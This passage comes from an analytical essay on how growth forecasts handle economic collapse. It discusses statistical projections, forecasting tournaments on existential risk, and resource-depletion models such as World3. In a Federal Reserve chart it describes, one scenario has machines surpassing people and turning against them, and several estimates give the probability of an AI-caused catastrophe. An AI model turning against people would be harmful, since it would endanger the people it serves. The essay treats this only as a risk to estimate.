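When a forecast comes from a statistical model, the assumptions and the data period matter more than the wording. *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction* (Müller and Watson, 2016) develops a method for projecting average growth up to 75 years ahead. The method assumes that changes in the economy are "second-order stationary", meaning that their average and their pattern of variation stay the same over time. It allows for long spells of slow or fast growth, but it cannot predict a kind of event that would change the pattern itself.

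The model of 113 countries by Müller and colleagues builds on this work. In the data, its global growth path follows the average income of the OECD countries, which rose ninefold between 1900 and 2017. The model represents national collapses through each country's distance from that path. For Liberia, the plausible outcomes fifty years ahead include income per person still below its 1960s level. But countries tend to drift back towards the global path, so the model treats a national collapse as one country falling behind a world that keeps growing.

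When Müller and colleagues projected each country from its own history alone, the results were often much gloomier than those of their joint model. For many poor countries, the range that should contain the outcome two times out of three now included fifty years of stagnation or collapse. The Central African Republic's economy, which had been shrinking, was projected to keep shrinking. Some of the separate projections were also unreasonable. They made South Korea more than six times as rich per person as the United States in a hundred years, which is a good reason to prefer the joint model. Still, much of the joint model's optimism about poor countries comes from assuming that they share a common growth path, and that path would fail in a global collapse.

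The low tail for the world as a whole depends on how much the trend in global growth can change over time. Müller and colleagues assumed a range of values for this before looking at the data, and a higher value widens the forecast. Using 118 years of data barely changed their estimate, because one century of global growth contains so little information about it. Fitting a normal curve to their two-in-three range for world growth over the next century gives about a 2% chance that the world ends up poorer per person. The model's own figure is probably somewhat higher, since it also allows for uncertainty about its settings. Both figures reflect the starting assumptions far more than any evidence about catastrophe.

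The model also mostly leaves out short disasters. Müller and colleagues filtered out movements lasting less than about 15 years before estimating the model, so a crash followed by a full recovery within a decade would mostly disappear from the data.

Official projections have the same limitation when they rest on the same kind of record. The growth projection in the US National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) uses data on 25 countries from 1870 to 2010 and on the whole world from 1950 to 2010. Lunsford and West (2023) examine the projections of output per person and productivity that the US Social Security Administration uses to judge whether it can pay future pensions. They find that these projections, including their ranges, are very similar to those from the best statistical models of past data. This is reassuring if the future resembles the past, but it also suggests that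 the official figures contain no separate allowance for a disaster with a 5% chance. The ranges should cover about two-thirds of outcomes, so they can't show a risk that small. The OECD's scenarios leave out collapse because they assume a fixed rate of technological improvement and smooth climate damage.

Rennert, Prest and Pizer (2021), with colleagues, deliberately left collapse out of their widely discussed projections to 2300 for Resources for the Future (RFF), an American research institute. They made the projections to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does over its lifetime. They started from the simulated paths of the 113-country model and adjusted them to fit a survey of growth economists. Unlike the organisers of the 2018 survey, they asked for the tails of the experts' forecasts, the 1st and 99th percentiles of income per person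 in the OECD countries in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300.

One expert's answers allowed for events that would end global civilisation, and Rennert and colleagues removed that expert from the final results. They explain in a footnote that such events were outside the scope of the survey and incompatible with the assumptions of US federal policy analysis, and that the answers "unreasonably distorted" the combined results towards extreme values. The decision is defensible for setting a carbon price, which is only useful if civilisation survives. The projections are therefore conditional on survival, but a reader who skips the footnote could easily mistake them for unconditional forecasts.

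These projections still include lesser catastrophes. When Rennert and colleagues asked what could cause very low growth, the experts most often named climate change, followed by world conflict, natural catastrophes and global health crises. The 1st percentile of their combined forecast for long-run growth is −0.6% a year. If that rate continued until 2300, income per person in the OECD countries would be less than a fifth of its present level. Adding a collapse branch to these projections would therefore involve some double counting, unless the branch is limited to events worse than the ones the experts had in mind.

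The same survey's treatment of climate change shows how hard it is to remove a risk from a forecast that already includes it. Rennert and colleagues planned to subtract climate damage later, so they asked the experts to leave it out of their growth forecasts. Two of the ten supplied separate figures without it. Several others replied that climate change was a main reason for their low forecasts, but that they could not separate its effect from everything else. The low tail therefore still includes some climate damage, which the later calculation subtracts a second time. A forecaster who asks experts to "ignore collapse" after they have given their answers is likely to have the same difficulty.

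The paper's online appendix, *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021), describes a further step that limits the statistical model's most extreme growth paths. For each length of time up to 150 years, the researchers looked up the slowest and fastest growth that any country had sustained. The slowest over fifty years was −2.4% a year, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 1954 to 2004. They set each limit at either this record or the extreme value from the expert survey (−0.88% or 5.1% a year), whichever was less strict, and moved any simulated path that went beyond the limit back to it. Under this rule, no country's income per person can be more than about 70% below its starting level after fifty years.

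The researchers had a good reason for trimming, because the most extreme paths came from the model's assumed probability curves and not from any data. The rule changes less than 1% of the values in each tail, so it barely affects an average. But those are the values anyone looking for collapse would need to examine, and applying the rule means assuming that nothing worse than anything on record can happen to a country in the future.

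Rennert and colleagues also tested how well the experts judged their own uncertainty, and gave more weight to those who did well. The eleven test questions covered topics such as growth in China since 1980, the accuracy of official forecasts of US economic growth and the number of days it takes to enforce a contract. The test is a sensible way to find people who are not overconfident about ordinary economics, but it provides no evidence of skill at judging global disasters, for which there are no comparable test questions.

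Many climate studies instead use the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about how population and the economy might develop. The storylines have no probabilities attached, so a reader can't add up the probability of those that include collapse. In slides presenting the RFF projections, Rennert (2021) notes that economic growth in all five falls within the middle 90% of the RFF range. None of them therefore has growth as low as the bottom 5% of the RFF distribution, which already excludes the end of civilisation. Two of the pathways have populations below the RFF's 5th percentile for most of the period to 2300, but this is because people in them have small families, not because of a disaster. A user of the SSPs has to supply both the collapse scenario and its probability.

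### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed of the recent forecasts about AI explicitly excludes collapse, even though debate about AI often turns to catastrophe. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, models the American economy up to 2030. Compared with what it would have been without AI, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one, where the economy is by then growing at 15% a year.

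Korinek and colleagues state that their three scenarios are not predictions and that they attach no probabilities to them. They list catastrophic risks, business cycles and financial disruption among their omissions, and add that any of these could be important in any scenario. An auditor needs no further evidence that the scenarios exclude collapse, and other forecasters would do well to copy the paragraph. The scenarios differ in how much AI might raise GDP, and none of them includes harm to GDP from AI or anything else. Readers could still miss this, because a range from "modest" to "extreme" looks as though it covers every outcome.

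The same paper includes a survey of 10,980 American adults, but it doesn't show whether they expect a collapse. Korinek and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do various cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it, how much it would raise productivity, whether it would replace or assist workers, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. Someone who expected AI to cause a catastrophe in 2029 could not say so. The researchers fed the median answers into the model and got a result close to the substantial scenario. The 8% rise in GDP that the survey implies is therefore the public's view of AI's effects assuming no catastrophe.

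Wynne and Derr, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, include human extinction in a chart of American GDP per person. The chart, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, starts in 1870 and shows several possible paths to 2050. One continues the historical trend of about 1.9% a year. Another adds 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth for a decade, which they consider a more reasonable guess about AI. A third rises steeply because machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends. In the extinction path, machines surpass people and turn against them.

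The chart is unusual in showing extinction, but it does not include extinction in a forecast. Wynne and Derr write that there is little empirical evidence for putting much weight on either extreme path. They give no probabilities, so the weight could be one in twenty or one in a million, a difference that matters a great deal. Their argument is also weaker for extinction than for an economic boom. A boom would probably show up in productivity figures as it got under way, so its absence from them is some evidence against it. Economic data could never contain a past human extinction, so the absence of one is hardly any evidence against a future extinction.

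The chart's vertical axis is also a problem, because output per person after extinction is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The chart shows no outcomes between extinction and steady growth either. A war or pandemic could leave Americans half as rich without AI causing it, and that outcome would be far from both the trend and the extinction line.

The hardest case is a survey whose forecasts include collapse by definition. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with a strong record and members of the public about the American economy in 2030 and 2050. It describes one set of answers as "unconditional (all-things-considered) forecasts", which reflect each respondent's overall views about AI and other trends and shocks. Because a collapse is a shock, these forecasts, read literally, already include it, and adding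 a collapse branch would count it twice.

The context suggests that the survey's "unconditional" forecasts leave out collapse. The survey uses the word to distinguish these forecasts from those that assume slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. A respondent would naturally read it as "without assuming any particular speed of AI progress", which is much narrower than "including the end of civilisation". The researchers also describe the answers as beliefs about the "likely trajectory" of the economy, and someone who thinks a collapse has a 5% chance could honestly leave it out of a likely trajectory. Their summary of why economists expected growth to stay close to its past rate lists historical averages, slow adoption, an ageing population, policy responses and possible bottlenecks in infrastructure, but does not mention catastrophe.

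The survey results don't show which of these readings is correct. In each of the five groups, the median respondent expected GDP growth of 2.5% a year, compared with official and private baselines of 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. If a respondent gave collapse a 5% chance and reported the median across all outcomes, that median would be the 47th percentile of their forecast without collapse. With a standard deviation of one percentage point in the growth forecast, including collapse lowers the answer by less than 0.1 percentage points. A respondent who rounds to the nearest half a percentage point would give the same answer with or without collapse.

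The probabilities of the AI scenarios don't show whether the forecast includes collapse either. Economists gave an average of 61% to moderate or rapid progress, leaving 39% for slow progress. A world that collapsed in 2028 would have to count as one of the three, presumably the slow one, just as a collapse in Davidson's tree would end up among the worlds with sub-exponential growth. Whether a median forecast like this one includes collapse matters little in practice, because the median would be nearly the same either way. It matters when someone uses the 2.5% as an average over all possible futures. A survey could avoid the ambiguity by asking each respondent for the probability of a defined collapse and, separately, for a growth forecast assuming no collapse.

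## Estimating the probability of collapse from any cause

Most published growth forecasts leave out collapse, so anyone who wants an unconditional forecast has to get the probability of collapse elsewhere. The evidence consists of counts of past disasters, models of particular dangers such as nuclear war, and surveys that ask people to estimate the probability. None of it directly measures the chance that GWP will halve and stay low. Forecasters end up relying most on the surveys because only they are meant to cover every cause.

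### Counting past disasters

Counting past events works best for disasters that have happened several times, such as great pandemics. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that forecasters in the 2022 tournament on risks to humanity used the historical record to estimate the chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. Their most common estimate was 0.3% to 0.35% per year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Some preferred rates as low as 0.1% or as high as 0.5%, because they disagreed about which centuries to count and how far to trust old death tolls.

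The final forecasts for a natural disease on that scale were much lower, about 4% among the generalists and 8% among the biology experts. Most participants thought that vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance had made the world safer. One team added that many of the worst epidemics, such as smallpox in the Americas, struck people who had never been exposed to a disease already common elsewhere, which can hardly happen in today's connected world. However, faster travel and ageing populations increase the risk. Even with centuries of data, judgements about how the world has changed altered the estimate by a factor of three to six.

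Historians can also count fallen states, such as the western Roman Empire. Suppose, for illustration, that states last 300 years on average and face the same risk every year. Each then has a 23% chance of falling in any 78-year period. In a world of ten such states, the chance of all ten falling in that period would be about 1 in 2.5 million if their fates were independent, and 23% if they always fell together. The answer depends almost entirely on how closely the fates of modern states are linked, which we can't learn from ancient history. The fall of a state also isn't always a collapse of civilisation, since many states fell because a neighbour conquered them, and their farmers went on farming.

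No worldwide collapse is on record. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have never happened, starts by treating every possible annual probability as equally plausible. If nothing has happened in n years, the chance of at least one event in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). For the next 78 years, this gives 1.5% if we count 5,000 years of recorded history, 28% if we count 200 years of industry, and 50% if we count only the 77 years from the first nuclear weapons to 2022. Most of the 5,000 years passed before anyone could have wrecked the world economy, while 77 years is too short to outweigh the formula's starting assumption. The record is enough to rule out a very high annual risk, but not to distinguish a 2% chance of collapse by 2100 from a 20% chance.

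### Modelling one danger at a time

A model of a single danger breaks it into steps. For nuclear war, these might be the chance of war, the number of cities hit, the amount of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere, the fall in harvests and the number of people who starve. Multiplying the probabilities gives an estimate, and the steps show where people disagree. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, generalists and nuclear experts gave nearly the same chance, 4% and 4.5%, that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, though only four experts answered. For human extinction through nuclear weapons by 2100, the experts' median was more than seven times the generalists'. The Institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, than about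 the chance of war.

The estimates for the first and last steps are weak. Because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, some forecasters counted near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis. If there were ten near misses, the chance of at least one war was 18% if each had a 2% chance of ending in war, and 65% if each had a 10% chance. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and some near misses may still be secret. Some forecasters thought that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would.

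Models are more reliable for natural dangers such as asteroids, which leave craters to count and don't depend on what people decide. But these dangers add very little to the total probability of collapse. In the tournament, the generalists' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 from natural causes other than disease was 0.05%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics a year or two ahead. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. The organisers recruited the experts through advertisements and by approaching university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work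 on existential risk.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. Later they worked in teams, and each team wrote a document giving the best argument for its median forecast, the arguments for plausible higher and lower figures, and the remaining disagreements. The main published results are medians of individual forecasts from the final stage, after participants had tried to persuade each other.

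Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the organisers gave prizes for well-argued reasons and, for questions about the years after 2030, used reciprocal scoring. Under this method, each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored more points the closer they came. The hope is that people who are good at this are also good at forecasting events, which some evidence supports over short periods.

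Superforecasters scored higher, but Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, points out that this was because they predicted each other better. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have often discussed forecasts with each other, so their advantage may come from familiarity. In both groups, high scorers tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts.

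The table gives the medians for 2100 under the tournament's definitions of catastrophe (at least 10% of humanity dead within five years) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left). The expert figures for each single cause come from experts on that cause.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
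| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% | – |

The figures for pathogens are the least reliable. The organisers feared that open discussion would spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about pathogens in a separate survey without debate. Only seven biology experts completed the final round.

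The two groups disagreed most about AI, and four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this is less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong, than if they were weighing the evidence methodically. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

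### How accurate the forecasters have been

The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

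Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did no better than a simple prediction of no change. Medians across participants were much more accurate than individual forecasts, which is a good reason to use the group's median rather than picking one forecaster's estimate.

These results don't show which group is right about 2100, because accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. They do cast doubt on the superforecasters' 2.1% for AI, since people who expected slow progress had less reason to expect an AI catastrophe. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or change the world as profoundly as that would. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median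 estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. If the superforecasters' estimate for an AI catastrophe rose in the same proportion, which is speculative, it would be about 9%, as much as their original figure for all causes together. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that when the organisers went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their forecasts.

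### Newer forecasts and Ord's estimate

The most useful recent figures come from a panel of AI experts that the same institute surveyed in May and June 2026, using the same definition of a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and 10% for one caused by AI, if AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. If AI is still only a capable assistant by then, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%.

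There is no published figure for the total risk in the slow case, but the median expert attributes about 30% of it to AI, which suggests a total of roughly 7%. If moderate progress falls in between, the panel's overall estimate is between 7% and 15%. This is lower than the 20% that experts gave in 2022, but the two panels had different members, so the change may not mean that anyone has become more optimistic.

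Other surveys use the same words for much smaller or much larger events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a 2026 survey of 272 experts that counted a loss of more than $100 billion, about a thousandth of annual world output, as a catastrophe. In a 2023 follow-up to the tournament, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked about existential catastrophe, which they defined as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". Such a collapse required world GDP to stay below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for a million years. After eight weeks of discussion, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among 11 people worried about AI and 0.12% among 11 sceptics.

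The best-known single estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and put the chance of one by 2120 at one in six, including 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pathogens and 0.1% from nuclear war. *The Extinction Tournament* finds his figure 16 times as high as the superforecasters' 1%, but it treats the figure as the chance of extinction by 2100, which is a different event and an earlier date.

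Ord's definition of existential catastrophe doesn't fit a growth forecast. A nuclear war that ruined the world economy until 2300 would not count if humanity eventually recovered, which helps to explain why his figure for nuclear war is so low. A permanent tyranny with a booming economy might count, although GWP would not fall. His one-in-six estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the chance of an economic collapse.

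### From catastrophe to collapse

A disaster that kills 10% of humanity need not cause a collapse. In the growth equation, with α again at one third, losing 10% of workers lowers output by 7% if machines, land and technology survive. Deaths alone would halve output only if they removed 65% of the workforce. A smaller death toll would have to come with the loss of power grids, trade or working governments. A collapse could also occur with fewer deaths than the tournament's threshold, for example if a cyberattack or a solar storm disabled power grids for years. A forecaster therefore needs two terms:

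P(collapse) = P(catastrophe) × P(collapse, given catastrophe) + P(no catastrophe) × P(collapse, given no catastrophe).

Nobody in the tournament estimated the second factor directly, but other answers give a lower bound. Because extinction counts as collapse, the superforecasters' medians of 1% for extinction and 9% for catastrophe imply that at least 11% of catastrophes lead to collapse. The experts' medians of 6% and 20% imply at least 30%.

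Another question asked about a fall of at least 70% in world production of the main crops within three years. Williams reports that both groups put the probability of this at around 6% by 2100, usually with nuclear war in mind. If every such crop failure led to a lasting collapse, about two thirds of catastrophes would become collapses on the superforecasters' estimates. This is probably too high, because harvests might recover within the ten years that a collapse has to last. The experts' answers are less consistent, because they gave extinction the same 6% as crop failure, which leaves no probability for a famine that people survive. These medians can therefore provide only rough limits.

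We can reasonably assume that between a third and two thirds of catastrophes lead to collapse. This gives a 3% to 6% chance of collapse using the superforecasters' probability of catastrophe, and 7% to 13% using the experts'. Adding a 1% chance of collapse without mass death makes the full range about 4% to 14%. The 1% is a guess, and the fraction of catastrophes that lead to collapse is partly a guess too.

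A more careful forecaster would choose a separate fraction for each cause. A pandemic leaves machines and buildings intact, so the fraction should be low for a natural disease that kills a tenth of humanity. It should be much higher for a nuclear war, which destroys cities and perhaps harvests. The fraction for nuclear war matters most, because nuclear weapons account for nearly half of the superforecasters' total.

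### Objections to the numbers

Many people doubt that anyone can put a meaningful number on events like these. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), co-written by two of the tournament's later organisers, describes slow feedback as a problem for such forecasts. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that researchers don't know how to get good forecasts of unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. The format of the question can also change the answer. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to give the risk of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the Institute thought that participants in the tournament, who were more used to probabilities, would be less affected, but nobody had tested this.

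This objection is much stronger against the figures for extinction than against those for catastrophe. People often use percentages like 9% and 20%, but few can intuitively distinguish 0.01% from 0.001%. Individual forecasts of extinction also varied enormously. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* converts them into annual risks and, after leaving out answers of exactly zero, finds that the 95th percentile is about 68,000 times the 5th. The mean is nearly six times the median. The mean is arguably the right choice for someone who thinks each participant is equally likely to be correct, but a few extreme answers can dominate it. Anyone with access to the individual forecasts should try both the mean and the median.

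Critics also question the choice of participants. In the comments on the Institute's announcement, one reader quotes the report's finding that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggests that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met.

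Selection probably explains some of the gap over AI, but there is little sign of it in the nuclear forecasts. Nuclear experts and experts in other fields both gave a median of 8% for a nuclear catastrophe, while general experts on existential risk gave slightly less, 7.2%. If concern about existential risk had pushed up the estimates, that last group would probably have given the highest figure. Treating 20% as the opinion of experts in general is still unwise. The superforecasters were not a neutral sample either, since their skill lay in questions where the world usually changes slowly.

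Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because anyone alive to consider the question will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk has been high or low. This mainly affects estimates of events that leave nobody behind. If the world economy had halved in the fourteenth century, there would still have been historians to record it, so the absence of such a collapse from the record is some evidence that the risk is low. For natural extinction risks, scientists can use evidence that doesn't depend on human survival, such as craters on the Moon, but no equivalent evidence exists for engineered pathogens or AI.

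Finally, a list of causes may leave out the one that leads to collapse. The tournament's nuclear questions, for example, did not cover accidents at power plants. The organisers partly avoided this problem by asking a separate question about all causes together. Ord's figures for AI, pathogens, nuclear war and natural disasters add up to about 13.4%, and his total is 16.7%, so roughly a fifth of his estimated risk comes from other causes.

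### Combining causes without double counting

If no two causes can occur together, the chance of at least one is the sum of their probabilities. If they are independent, it is

P(any cause) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

The superforecasters' probabilities for the five causes of catastrophe combine to 8.0% by the first method and 7.8% by the second. At such low probabilities, the choice of method hardly matters. If the causes tend to occur together, the total is lower still, but it can't fall below the probability of the most likely cause, 4%.

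When asked directly, the superforecasters put the total at just over 9%, which is more than the sum of their estimates for the listed causes. The difference is larger for extinction, where the listed causes add up to 0.47% and the direct answer was 1%. The remainder may represent causes missing from the list, although medians from separate questions don't have to add up. The experts' direct answer of 20% was instead lower than the total for their four causes, which is 24% by addition or 22% if the causes are independent. But a different small group of experts estimated each cause, so nobody held this combination of views.

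Double counting is more likely when one disaster has several causes. If an AI system released an engineered pathogen, the result could count as both an AI catastrophe and a biological one. *Superforecasting long term risks and climate change* reports a 1% forecast that humanity will go extinct by 2100 and would not have done so without climate change, even if other causes contributed. The tournament's superforecasters also gave a 1% chance of extinction from all causes combined. Adding the two would count many of the same futures twice, such as extinction in a nuclear war that would not have happened without climate change.

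The safest method is to estimate the total probability first and then divide it among the causes, because a mistake in the division leaves the total unchanged. This division requires assigning each collapse to a single cause, for example the event that first pushed GWP below the threshold. With individual forecasts, it is also better to combine the causes for each person before averaging across people. Participants who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons, and averaging each cause separately hides this correlation.

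### Turning a century figure into an annual hazard

A growth model that runs year by year needs a hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If P is the probability over n years and the hazard is constant, the hazard is

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

The superforecasters' 9% chance of catastrophe between the start of 2023 and the end of 2100 is equivalent to about 0.12% a year over those 78 years, and the experts' 20% is equivalent to about 0.29%. The range of 4% to 14% for collapse is equivalent to 0.05% to 0.19% a year. A forecast that starts in 2027 covers only 74 years, so at the same annual hazard the 9% falls to 8.6% and the 20% to 19%.

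A constant hazard is a simplification, and the tournament's figures show when it fails. Participants also gave probabilities for 2030 and 2050, so one can calculate the average hazard in each period. The table gives these averages for catastrophes.

| Forecast from 2022 | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause, superforecasters | 0.11% a year | 0.15% | 0.11% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
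| AI, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| AI, AI experts | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |

A constant hazard approximates the superforecasters' beliefs well for all causes together but poorly for AI, because they expected the risk from AI to be about thirty times as high after 2030 as before. For rapid AI progress, the 2026 panel forecast a hazard from AI of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and half that afterwards. A forecaster who applies the superforecasters' 2022 pattern today would place too little of the risk in the next few years. Economic growth can also raise hazards, in which case the growth model has to calculate them.

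Uncertainty about the hazard can also make the estimated hazard change over time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is fragile, with a 90% chance of collapse by 2100, and otherwise there is no risk. The overall chance of collapse is again 9%. The hazard starts at 0.29% a year and falls to about 0.03% by the end of the century, because each year without a collapse makes it less likely that the world is fragile. Half of the total probability of collapse falls in the first 20 years or so, compared with 38 years under a constant hazard. If a collapse permanently slows growth, the earlier dates mean a larger average loss of output by 2100, even though the probability of collapse is the same.

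## Using models in which growth itself brings on collapse

If growth uses up something the economy needs, or produces weapons and pathogens that could wreck it, the chance of collapse depends on the growth path. A forecaster who applies the same annual hazard to every path will then overestimate the risk on some paths and underestimate it on others. A constant hazard is appropriate for dangers that the economy doesn't affect, such as asteroids, which arrive equally often whether GWP grows at 1% a year or 30%.

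### Models in which resources run out

The best-known model of this kind is World3, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the Club of Rome and described in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It simulates the world from 1900 to 2100 in five linked sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two feedbacks drive growth, as Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) explain in *Recalibration of limits to growth*. A larger population has more children, who have their own children 15 to 30 years later. More industrial capital produces more output to invest in further capital. The other sectors set limits, such as the maximum area of farmland.

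In the standard run, resources become scarce first. As mines and wells get harder to exploit, industry must put more of its capital into extraction, until investment no longer replaces the machines that wear out. Industrial output falls, followed by food production and population. Births and pollution respond to changing conditions only after long delays, so the world grows past its limits before it slows down.

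In World3, a collapse still occurs if the initial resources are doubled, but pollution becomes the cause. Extra resources delay depletion only slightly when use grows exponentially. A resource that would last 200 years at today's rate of use lasts about 80 years if its use grows by 2% a year. Twice the stock lasts about 110 years at the same growth rate.

Several researchers have compared World3 with what happened after 1972. Graham Turner found in 2008, and again in 2012, that the standard run fitted best. *The Limits to Growth model* (Herrington, 2022) describes a comparison of a later version of the model with newer data. The closest matches were the scenario with doubled resources and one with very rapid technological progress, in which industry keeps growing until steep declines near the end of the century.

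Nebel and colleagues went further and recalibrated the model. They ran it repeatedly, varying 35 settings, and kept the values that best matched about 50 years of data on population, industry, food, pollution and other variables. This reduced their overall measure of error by 18% compared with the standard run. The fit improved most for industrial output and pollution, but got worse for food, resources and human welfare. The recalibrated model still collapses, starting in the coming decade, although most variables peak higher and a few years later.

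A good fit to past data is weak evidence about whether the collapse will happen. All the scenarios that researchers compared show growth for most of the period with data, so the data can hardly be used to tell their endings apart. The standard run's collapse also depends on the stock of non-renewable resources, which Nebel and colleagues doubt anyone will ever know exactly. They used fossil fuel consumption as a substitute. They hoped that the recalibration would indicate roughly when a collapse might begin and why, but they stress that the original team never meant its scenarios as exact predictions.

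Economists have criticised this kind of modelling since the 1970s. In 1973 William Nordhaus dismissed the method as "measurements without data". Others argued that the modellers underestimated human inventiveness and neglected prices. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, switch to alternatives and look for new sources. How long the resource lasts depends on the strength of this response. If the economy in the example above needs 1% less of the resource per unit of output each year, the stock lasts 110 years instead of 80. If it needs 3% less, annual use keeps falling and all future use adds up to no more than 100 years' worth at today's rate, so the resource never runs out.

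Defenders of World3 reply that critics treat one scenario as a forecast, even though the collapse persisted under many assumptions about resources, technology and policy. A later version of the model added a sector for technology that adapts to problems. Nebel and colleagues also cite Ugo Bardi's history of the debate, in which he finds that some early critics were too optimistic, since extraction technology still lags behind what they expected.

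These replies answer the criticism that World3 ignores technology, but they do not show that its technology responds to scarcity as strongly as it would in a real market. A result that appears under many different settings can still come from equations that all the runs share. *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) cites research that found World3 is also sensitive to its settings and starting conditions. Some newer models can be criticised for the same reason as World3's treatment of technology. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) lists substitution, adaptation and technological change that responds to the economy among its omissions, and does not present its results as a calibrated prediction.

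The HANDY model (Human and Nature Dynamics) adds inequality. Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay published it in 2014 to study how pre-industrial societies collapse. In the model, commoners turn nature into wealth that supports both them and the elites, who consume more per person. A society can collapse because it uses nature faster than nature regrows, or because the elites take so much that the commoners starve. In the second case, nature recovers but few people are left to work it.

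*Ensemble Kalman Inverse Parameter Estimation for Human and Nature Dynamics Two* (Karpovich, 2023) extends the HANDY model to the industrial era. The extended model, HANDY2, runs from 1700 to 2200 and includes investment, technology, movement between classes and three types of energy: sources that regrow (such as wood), sources that run out (such as coal) and renewable flows. An algorithm adjusts many sets of parameters together until the model matches historical estimates of population and energy use.

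The simulations suggest that world population may collapse by 2200 under current policies because resources run out. In other runs, voluntary family planning, lower inequality and above all a rapid expansion of renewable energy prevent this. Karpovich puts the danger in the next 100 to 200 years, so a forecast that ends in 2100 would miss much of it. The projected collapse also depends on the questionable assumption that policies will stay the same for generations.

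In a single run of World3 or HANDY2, collapse happens at a definite date or not at all, and faster growth tends to bring the date forward. Neither model supplies a hazard rate, but a forecaster could estimate the probability of collapse by running the model with many plausible settings and counting the share of runs that collapse before 2100. That estimate is only as reliable as the choice of settings, and the forecaster also has to allow for the chance that the equations are wrong.

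### Roodman's model with natural resources

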